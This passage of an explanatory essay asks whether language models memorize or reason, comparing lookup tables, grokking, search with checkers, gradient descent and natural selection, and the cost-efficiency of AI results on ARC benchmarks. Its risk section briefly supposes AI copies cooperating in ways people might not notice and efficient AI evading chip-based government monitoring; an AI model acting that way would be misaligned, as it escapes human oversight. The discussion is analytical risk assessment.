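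The researchers also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could continue it exactly. Models trained on very little text could do this for every training passage. Those trained on a lot of text did it no more often for training passages than for ones they had never seen. Reproducing a passage therefore doesn't prove that a model stored it. However, the researchers had removed duplicates from the training text. Ordinary training data repeats some passages many times, which makes them easier to memorize.

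These figures rule out a table with a separate entry for each prompt, but not a compressed store that matches each prompt to the most similar examples. To test for the second, researchers have to look at how models produce their answers.

### From memorized sums to a procedure

The clearest example of a network that stops relying on memorized answers comes from modular addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again at 0 after 112. They showed it about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After thousands more rounds of training on the same pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly too.

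Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned each number into positions on several circles, used trigonometry to combine the positions of the two numbers, and read off the sum. This procedure developed gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorizing. Once the procedure worked, further training removed the memorized answers.

Researchers call this delayed shift to general answers "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation. They also say the network usually becomes simpler during the shift. Even so, the finished network wouldn't "know" addition by Choi's definition, because it handles only 113 numbers and would have to grow to handle more.

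This network's training penalized large parameters, and the general procedure could produce the right answers with smaller ones. Such pressure toward simplicity can lead a network to a general method even when it has plenty of room to memorize. The answers to this network's training pairs amount to about 26,000 bits, and its more than 200,000 parameters could store many times that, so lack of space can't explain why it changed its method.

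### Evidence from larger models

Yetman argues that language models also use internal representations, which he defines as states that carry information about something and help the model deal with it reliably. One of his examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or a board. Its makers trained a version on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. When tested on the full game, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time.

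*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the Othello network. They trained a separate program to tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and its error rate was 1.7%. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, because the program might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. The researchers therefore changed the activity to correspond to a different board, and the network's moves changed to fit that board.

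In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge appeared in English, in another language or in a picture. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers raised this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. In this respect, Claude resembles McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha, where changing one entry would change every answer about her husband, and differs from Block's table, which has no such entry.

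Defenders of the lookup-table view can reply that models use a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. Yetman gives the example of a translation program that has stored French words for "cat" and "kitten" but not "kitty". If it compares pairs of letters, it will match "kitty" most closely to "kitten" and answer *chaton*. He argues that the stored letter patterns are themselves representations, so this reply only describes one way models could represent things. That is a good answer to people who think models have no representations, but it doesn't refute *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, which claims only that models do badly on tasks unlike those in their training. The Othello network doesn't refute that claim either, because the new positions it faced were still from the game it was trained on.

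### Where recall does the work

Some experiments do find models relying on recall. For *Memorization ≠ Understanding* (2025), Ma, Li and colleagues made up 500 facts, such as that a director called Paxton had presented a film idea to a producer called Helen and an actor called Blake. They wrote ten versions of each fact and trained ten small models on them. Given the start of a training sentence, the models completed it exactly 76–87% of the time. When asked who had played which part, such as who the director was, the models gave answers that matched exactly only 10–24% of the time. Also training the models on some of these questions raised the share of exact matches on the rest to 16–31%.

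The result shows that a model can learn a sentence without being able to use the fact it states. It is weaker evidence about understanding in general, because the models had to answer from memory, which is harder than answering with the sentence about Paxton in view. The largest model also had only 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

Models have also seen many test questions during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. On average, the models showed signs of having memorized 72.5% of the sampled questions. Most became less accurate when the questions were reworded or referred to things indirectly, and accuracy in law and ethics fell by an average of 20 percentage points. Familiar wording had therefore raised their scores, but the models weren't simply looking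 up answers, because a table that needed an exact match would have failed on every reworded question.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a more careful sceptical position. Its defenders accept that models produce new text, but say the models mostly interpolate, meaning they handle cases similar to their training examples, and often fail on very different ones. They cite models that solve a problem but fail when its phrasing or structure is changed in a way that shouldn't matter.

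Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which mechanism a model uses for a particular task instead of what kind of system it is overall. The same model may recite a famous speech from memory, use a rough rule of thumb for one sum and follow a general procedure for another. Much of the evidence on both sides fits this view, since each experiment tests only a few tasks.

### Proofs that nobody had written

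Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model only looks up known answers, because no training text contains their solutions. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. Whether VP equals VNP was a central question about how hard certain formulas are to compute, and it had been open since the late 1970s.

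The lookup-table theory could still allow for such a proof. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* says a model can do a rare task if it can divide it into common ones, and a long proof might consist of steps that each resemble something in the training data. But mathematicians also build proofs largely from known techniques, and choosing and combining them is much of the work. If a solution to a problem experts had failed to solve for over forty years counts as "sufficiently similar" to earlier work, the theory needs a criterion, set in advance, for what would not count, because otherwise it can explain any success after the fact.

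The proofs don't show how the models found them, because a correct proof looks the same whether its author saw the main idea at once or first tried a million ideas that failed. Live Science reported that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, released in September 2026, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, which would allow a great deal of trial and error.

### Sampling with a checker

The simplest way to combine a language model with trial and error is to have it produce many answers and keep those that pass a check. The checker might run a program on test cases or verify each step of a formal proof. If each answer has an independent probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

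1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 100 answers give a 63% chance of success and 500 give over 99%.

In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect a model's ability to fix bugs in real software. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each, and when it made 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56% of them. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode produced up to a million programs for one programming problem and discarded about 99% of them because they failed the examples in the problem statement.

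This resembles exhaustive search, since more attempts bring more success and a failed attempt doesn't improve the next one. But a trained model starts with far better candidates. Suppose only one string of 300 bits, or about 38 characters, solves a problem. Random guessing would take about 2^300, or 2 × 10^90, attempts on average. If a trained model needs only about 1,000, or 2^10, its training accounts for 290 of the 300 bits of optimization power, and trial and error for the other 10.

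Levin's universal search is similar, but it favours short programs, whereas a language model favours whatever its training has made likely. A model needs about 1/p attempts to find an answer that it produces with probability p, and training makes this practical by raising p for the kinds of answers people want. If p is almost zero, the model is no more useful than blind search. Unlike exhaustive search, it may also keep repeating the same mistake and never reach the right answer.

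When correct answers are rare, the checker must almost never accept a wrong one. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Out of 10,000 answers, it will accept about eleven, of which only one is right. This method suits mathematics so well partly because programs that verify formal proofs almost never make such mistakes, whereas essays and business plans have no comparable checker.

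Many AI agents also use more feedback than pass or fail. An agent that reads an error message, finds the faulty line and changes it is more like the thief who listens for clicks than one who tries every combination.

### Evolution with a language model

Some systems keep the best candidates and use a language model to improve them. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, worked on the cap set problem, among others. In one version, the aim is to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. The grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, so there are 2^6,561, or about 10^1,975, possible sets. A language model wrote short programs for choosing which points to add to a set, and another program scored the results. FunSearch then gave the model some of the best programs, and the model wrote new ones. FunSearch found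 a set of 512 points, when the largest known had been 496.

DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It used stronger models than FunSearch and could change whole programs instead of a single short function. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples from its language models, whereas FunSearch had used millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the comparison method, which applies a 1969 technique twice.

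These systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because programs differ, their differences affect whether the system reuses them, and new programs resemble the ones they came from. But the variation is far from random. The model was trained on a great deal of code, is given earlier programs and their scores, and proposes changes that have some chance of making sense. It can also change several interdependent parts of a program at once, which is difficult for natural selection when none of the changes helps alone.

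In DeepMind's tests, AlphaEvolve did worse when it couldn't build on its earlier programs, and also when it used only a small language model, so both the search and the model matter. The comparison with FunSearch suggests that better models can replace a lot of trial and error, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Most training uses gradient descent. The computer measures the model's error on some examples, then calculates how the error would change if each parameter increased slightly. It adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error:

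new w = w − η × (change in error per unit change in w)

Here w is one parameter and η is a small number that sets the step size. At each step, a method called backpropagation calculates the direction for all the parameters at once, even if there are a trillion of them. This takes only about twice as much computation as running the model on the same examples.

An organism's death provides no comparable information for natural selection. Branwen compares natural selection to a business owner learning only whether the business went bankrupt. With gradient descent, the owner would learn after each day how a slight change to any price, wage or order would have affected profits.

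The advantage of gradient descent over random changes grows with the number of parameters. Suppose a method makes a small random change to all P parameters and keeps it if the error falls. When P is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one, so a random step typically changes the error by about 1/√P as much as a gradient step of the same length. With a trillion parameters, that is about a millionth, and half of the random steps increase the error.

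But selection does better when only a few directions matter. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues further trained language models with billions of parameters by making random changes to copies of a model, scoring the copies and moving the model toward the better ones. They needed only about 30 copies per round, and the results were competitive with standard methods on several tasks. This probably worked because the original training had left the models in a state that many different small changes could improve. It doesn't mean selection could have trained the models from scratch with a reasonable amount of compute.

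Gradient descent shares some of natural selection's weaknesses. It makes whatever small change helps now, even if a different change would lead to a better result later. It also has trouble learning parity rules, because every partly correct guess does equally badly, which leaves little slope to follow.

On some theories, an internal state represents something only if a selective process gave it that role, as evolution did for the parts of an eye. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process. Gradient descent does keep and strengthen internal states because of what they contribute to the model's success. But it usually works on a single model, without a population in which some members leave more descendants than others. The similarity may be enough for a theory of representation, but it has little bearing on efficiency, because natural selection needs many trials to establish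 which changes help, while gradient descent calculates this directly.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the initial training, can give feedback more like natural selection's. A model attempts a task and receives a score, which may be only a pass or fail. An agent may get one such score after working for hours on a program, whereas a model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token. Gradient descent still turns the score into a direction in which to adjust each parameter, but a single score can't show which of the agent's decisions were good, so training has to compare many attempts.

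Neither gradient descent nor natural selection plans ahead, but both can produce systems that do. Natural selection produced engineers who think through a design before they build it, and training has produced agents that plan a proof before they write it. Calling the training process unintelligent therefore doesn't settle whether the trained model is intelligent.

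## If an AI system's ability is bought with more resources, is it less intelligent, and does that matter?

Developers have made AI models more capable largely by using more resources, both to train them and to compute each answer. If intelligence is efficiency, extra resources make a model more intelligent only when its achievements grow faster than the resources it uses. Whether they do depends on the task and on which resources are counted. Whether a system counts as more intelligent in this sense matters little for judging how much harm it could do, but its efficiency helps predict who will use it and how widely.

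### What a model and a person cost

Companies rarely publish the resources used to train their best models, so most figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost about $490 million. The leading models of 2026 probably required more. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words.

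Computation is the hardest figure to estimate for a person. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that matching a brain would probably take 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, with 10^15 as a middle value. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear up to 100 million words by age 13. At that rate, they would hear up to about 150 million by 20.

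| | Training an AI model | A person up to age 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 5 × 10^26 operations | 6 × 10^23 operations | 800 |
| Words | 27 trillion | 150 million | 180,000 |
| Energy | 310 GWh | 3.5 MWh (brain only) | 90,000 |

The ratio for computation could be anywhere from 8 to 80,000, depending on where in Carlsmith's range the brain falls. The ratio for words makes models look like very slow learners, but people also take in much more than words. Neuroscientists have estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 20 years of waking life, one eye therefore sends about 4 × 10^15 bits, more than three times as many as the raw text of 36 trillion tokens contains. Visual input doesn't explain the gap, though, because people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well.

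Once trained, a model can use little energy to answer a prompt. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. Few people could write a page on an unfamiliar subject in that time. A company also trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it has chips for, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

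### Evolution's computation

Evolution shaped the brains people are born with. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that this took about 10^41 computational operations, and she used the figure as one guide to how many it might take to train an AI system that would transform the economy. In round numbers, she assumed that about 10^21 animals, most of them as simple as tiny worms, were alive at any time since the first neurons appeared at least 10^16 seconds ago, and that each one's nervous system performed about 10^4 operations a second.

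Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had published a much wider range in 2012. They estimated that simulating 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution would take a computer between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to finish in a year, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The figure depends mostly on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Cotra's estimate falls inside this range, but the range covers thirteen powers of ten, which is too wide for a precise comparison.

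Both estimates cover only nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating food, weather and bodies, which could take far more computation. But an engineer could skip much of evolution's waste.

Cotra's figure for evolution is about 2 × 10^14 times the computation that trained Grok 4. If we count evolution as part of a person's training, the model is by far the more efficient learner. But the model learned from text written by people, whose brains evolved, so it is hard to justify counting evolution only for the person.

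### Puzzles that programs can solve by force

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is the longest-running attempt to take resources into account when testing AI. François Chollet created it in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be that loose squares fall to the bottom, or that the largest shape changes colour.

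The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and plots each system's score against its cost. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

The first version of ARC-AGI failed to exclude brute force. In the 2020 competition, most successful entries started with a list of simple operations, such as rotating or cropping a grid, and tried combinations until one turned every example grid into its partner. The winner solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one team, so nearly half were vulnerable to this kind of search.

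This works when rules are short. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer can test almost instantly, but 10^12 six-step programs. The choice of operations also matters a lot. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes an interview in which Chollet says that with a suitable programming language, "extremely crude, basic, brute force program iteration" can reach human level on ARC. In that case, some of the credit belongs to whoever designed the language.

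Language models did worse than brute-force search on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although GPT-4o took far more computation to train.

### The price of a puzzle

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 broke this pattern. It was one of the first models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and ARC Prize tested it with two budgets:

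| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

A person would solve the puzzles for about $5 each. In both tests a single attempt took about 56,000 tokens, so the higher score came from more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as much computation raised the score by 12 percentage points, or 1.6 points per doubling. These results are the clearest case of bought ability among the ARC scores, because the same model did better when given more computation. As Chollet said of an earlier model, o1, in the interview, nobody can give such a system a fixed score without limiting its computation.

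Even the costs are uncertain. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize estimated its costs from the prices of related models and revised the estimates twice. Chollet and colleagues give the costs of the same two tests as $200 and $20,000 per puzzle.

ARC Prize denied that o3 had succeeded through brute force alone, arguing that no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to the same score. That is a fair point about the 75.7%, which took only six attempts, but it is less convincing about the last 12 points.

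The price then fell quickly. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% about a year later for around $12 per puzzle, roughly 1/390 of the price of o3's more expensive run. They attribute much of the saving to making fewer attempts in parallel. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88 per puzzle, less than it would cost to pay a person.

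None of these prices include training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles at a total cost, including training, of less than a fifth of a cent per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solves about twice as many, but a model like it costs vastly more to train. If ARC puzzles were all that mattered, Vakde's network would be far more efficient on any measure that included training. But it can't do anything else, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 also writes software and answers questions about law.

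### Making brute force harder

Chollet and colleagues released a second version of ARC in March 2025, partly to make it "less brute-forcible". The new puzzles combine several rules or require many steps, each depending on the last, so a search has to cover far more programs. People took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle, and 75% of their attempts succeeded.

The 2020 competition winner fell from 17% on the old puzzles to 1.6% on the new ones. The public release of o3 fell just as sharply, from 53% to 3%. The new puzzles were hard for every system at the time, so they didn't separate brute force from reasoning very well.

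The competition's hardware limits let us compare systems from different years on roughly equal budgets. Entrants must run their systems offline, within 12 hours, on four modest graphics chips. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score in the 2025 competition as 24%, at about 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and that the best reached 91.25%. Yi-Chia Chen built the best system and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

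Running such a system takes little energy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four L4 chips, which draw at most 72 watts each. In 12 hours they use no more than 3.5 kilowatt-hours. If the run covered 120 puzzles, that is at most 29 watt-hours per puzzle, compared with 0.9 for a brain that takes 2.7 minutes. The system therefore uses at most about 30 times as much energy as the brain, which is far smaller than the 90,000-fold difference in training. But the competition doesn't limit the resources used for training, and Frieder started with an open model that a company had already trained.

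It is also unclear how new the puzzles were to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours that ARC assigns to numbers, although nobody had told it those assignments or that the puzzle came from ARC. A score per dollar doesn't reveal this kind of preparation. Under Chollet's definition, it counts as experience, so the model would get less credit.

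### Counting moves

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers considered counting data, time, computation and risk, and chose a single measure that was meant to stand for all of them, the number of moves a player makes. If a person needs h moves to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

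(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The designers rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

This rule penalizes an agent that tries every option in the game, but not one that calculates the result of every option before moving, because reasoning and the use of other programs don't count as moves. A system like AIXI, which considers every possible future before it acts, could therefore score very well after an enormous amount of computation.

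At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Scores then rose faster than almost anyone had expected. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with the launch scores and those in Faisal's report.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
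| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own set-up |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% with OpenAI's own set-up |

In one test with OpenAI's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in this kind of efficiency even after AI could finish the games. By ARC Prize's measure, the model learned new games more efficiently than people did.

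By cost, the model was less efficient than the people who tested the games. Its 99.9% result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize also compares the model's bill with the electricity a brain would use, worth about 0.07 cents per game, and suggests that this is the closer comparison. It makes the model look about half a million times as expensive, but it is unfair because OpenAI's prices also cover chips, buildings and staff.

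The set-up affected efficiency as much as the model did. In ARC Prize's standard test, a model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down and lost the rest of its reasoning after each move, which would hurt a person's performance too. OpenAI's set-up also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves. On games that Astra solved both ways, this roughly halved the number of tokens it used. OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model. Its *How Two Settings Tripled Our ARC-AGI-3 Scores* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

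A system that reasons longer can also cost less overall if it makes fewer mistakes. In the standard test, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% when it did no extra reasoning, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% when it reasoned as much as possible.

### One proof and fifty calculations

Two results from autumn 2026 show how much the resources needed to answer a question depend on the question. The first is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

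The second comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. Most would take a specialist up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. A physicist earning $50 an hour would cost $400 for a day's work. If each of the Navier–Stokes agents cost just $1 an hour, that proof would have cost as much as 380,000 of these calculations.

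The difference comes mostly from the problems. Chandra and colleagues describe theirs as "turn-the-crank" research, in which the solver adapts known techniques to a new case. Nobody knew which techniques would settle the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents also weren't necessarily less efficient than people at solving it. At 2,000 hours a year, 880,000 hours is 440 years of work for one person, and mathematicians had probably spent more than that on the problem without solving it.

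The physics results also show what goes wrong with a simple ratio. Here are four of the five agents that the researchers tested, with access to the web:

| Agent | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.37 | 0.8 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $5.23 | 4.6 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $2.79 | 18 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $1.39 | 38 million |

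Of the four agents, DeepSeek's model solved the most problems per dollar but the fewest per token, because its tokens are very cheap. If intelligence is measured by solutions per dollar, it is the most intelligent of the four, but few physicists would agree, as it failed nearly half the problems. Dividing by cost also counts all solved problems equally, although the extra ones Astra solved were probably the hardest.

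Including the cost of training changes these sums. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems, many of which relied on formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature, so some of the work behind a $2.33 answer took place during training. OpenAI hasn't said what Astra cost to train. If it cost $490 million, as Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, training would add nearly $10 million per problem if divided among these 50 problems, or 49 cents per task if divided among a billion tasks.

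### What does scaling buy?

Some people conclude that scaling buys power and leaves intelligence where it was. The two o3 tests support them, since 1,024 attempts by one model don't make it a better model, just as a rich person doesn't become smarter by hiring more assistants. Training also shows diminishing returns. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell in proportion to

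C^(−0.05)

where C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation reduced the error by about 11%, and by this formula halving it would take about a million times as much.

But small improvements in prediction can greatly increase what a model achieves. If a task has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the task without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model's achievements can therefore grow faster than the resources it uses, even if its error rate falls slowly.

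Others think that scaling helps models find general procedures, which make the finished model efficient. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same level of error, so size made them better learners and didn't just let them store more. The ARC games are stronger evidence that a finished model can learn efficiently, however many resources its training used. GPT-6 Astra took fewer moves than people did in games whose rules nobody had explained, and it wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked.

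The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for scaling in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build in human knowledge. This helped at first, but simpler methods that used more computation eventually did better. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, some researchers complained that people didn't play chess by brute force, and Sutton thought they were sore losers.

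Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper. Researchers who assume their computing power will stay fixed can improve their programs only by adding knowledge, and Sutton thinks they waste their time because much faster computers soon arrive. He was advising researchers on what works, so people who define intelligence as efficiency can accept his account of which methods succeeded and still call those methods unintelligent.

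In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models imitate what people say, have no real goal in the world and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. He wasn't sure that they were an example of the bitter lesson, because they use huge amounts of computation but also depend on human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

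Some of this criticism is now out of date. Models now get much of their training from attempting tasks and receiving scores, and Astra learned the rules of ARC's games by playing them. But its parameters didn't change as it played, so it kept what it learned only in its notes and saved reasoning. Sutton could still say that a person who plays fifty games is better prepared for the next one, while Astra starts each game with the same parameters.

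A more practical approach is to set aside the word "intelligence" and measure how quickly the resources needed for a fixed ability fall. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Using more resources doesn't improve this measure, which avoids the problem with the o3 scores.

Even so, the gain in efficiency depends on the developer's budget. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the gain since 2012 came from changes, chiefly the switch to transformers, that save much more computation in large models than in small ones. A developer with a small budget would have seen far less progress. Falling prices are an even rougher guide to efficiency, because they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies.

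### Does the label matter for risk?

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argued that people can discuss whether AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale without deciding whether it is intelligent. He wrote that the idea of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for that discussion. If an AI breaks into computer networks, builds dangerous technology and kills everyone, it makes no difference that someone called it merely mechanical. An AI that can hardly influence the future can't do much good or harm, whatever people call it.

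Antibiotic resistance shows that an optimizer can cause great harm without any thought. When a drug kills most of the bacteria in a patient, those with a protective mutation survive and multiply. In 2016, Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues filmed this on a giant dish with bands of antibiotic that got stronger towards the middle. Within about ten days, *E. coli* had spread into a band with 1,000 times the dose that stopped the original bacteria. A study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

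Natural selection among bacteria doesn't aim to kill people, and most of its trials fail. It succeeds because each bacterium takes few resources to produce and there are so many of them. An inefficient search can be just as dangerous as an efficient one if it has enough resources to run the trials.

However, optimization power in bits is a poor measure of danger. A program that plays a thousand perfect games of chess achieves about 205,000 bits and harms nobody, while a decision whether to launch a missile is a single bit. Bits measure how rare an outcome is, but assessing danger also requires knowing what the outcome is, how many kinds of problem the system can solve, and what it has access to, such as money, laboratories or other computers.

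Patel (2026) thinks discussions of AI risk often ignore power (*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*). He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists don't run the world, and political leaders have power because millions of people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Training AI models to write code therefore needn't make them powerful. Patel expects automated companies to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone.

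A reader replied that thousands of copies of one capable model could cooperate in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice. The copies would get much of the help they need from each other, while a lone genius has to win other people's trust. This is a good answer to the comparison with physicists, though the copies would still need access to the outside world, which people can limit.

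Patel's examples are a better argument against using intelligence as a guide to risk than against Yudkowsky's position. Hanson complained that optimization power doesn't separate intelligence from wealth and power. That is a defect in a measure of intelligence but an advantage when judging danger, because a system with a billion dollars and many loyal employees can do more harm than an equally clever one without them.

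### What efficiency predicts

A wasteful system can be as dangerous as an efficient one, but efficiency affects how many people can use it. Running o3 on the 400 public ARC puzzles with the larger budget cost ARC Prize $760,000. At Claude Opus 4.6's price per puzzle, the same run would have cost about $750. If the ability were finding weaknesses in computer networks, mainly governments and large companies could afford it at the first price, while most criminals could afford it at the second.

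An ability that is expensive to use today may soon be cheap. In December 2024, o3 needed more than $4,000 per puzzle to score 87.5%, and about fourteen months later a better score cost less than $2 per puzzle. Anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities should therefore give it a generous budget, even if few users could afford that much today.

Rising efficiency also weakens rules based on training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model as capable as one that needs 10^25 operations today will need only 10^24 in a little over two years, which is below the threshold. Such a threshold also doesn't count the computation used to run the model after training.

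The cost of running a system limits how many copies can work at once, which affects its speed. The Navier–Stokes agents finished in 88 hours because there were so many of them. But more copies help only with work that they can divide. If a fraction s of a task has to happen in sequence, n agents can finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 10,000 agents are less than ten times as fast as one. If the share is a thousandth, they are about 900 times as fast.

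Finally, efficiency determines how much a system can improve without new hardware. Frieder's ARC system uses a model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 352 gigabytes, but the four chips have only 96 in total. To make the model fit, Frieder removed some parts and stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter. Together with better open models, work of this kind raised the best competition score from 24% to 91% in about a year on much the same hardware.

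The human brain suggests there may be a lot of room for further improvement. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second and uses 700 watts. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, one such chip matches a brain's raw speed, though it uses 35 times as much power. Nobody knows how to get a person's full range of abilities out of a single chip. If an AI system found a way, every existing data centre could run thousands of such minds, and a government that monitored only new chips and buildings would not detect the change.
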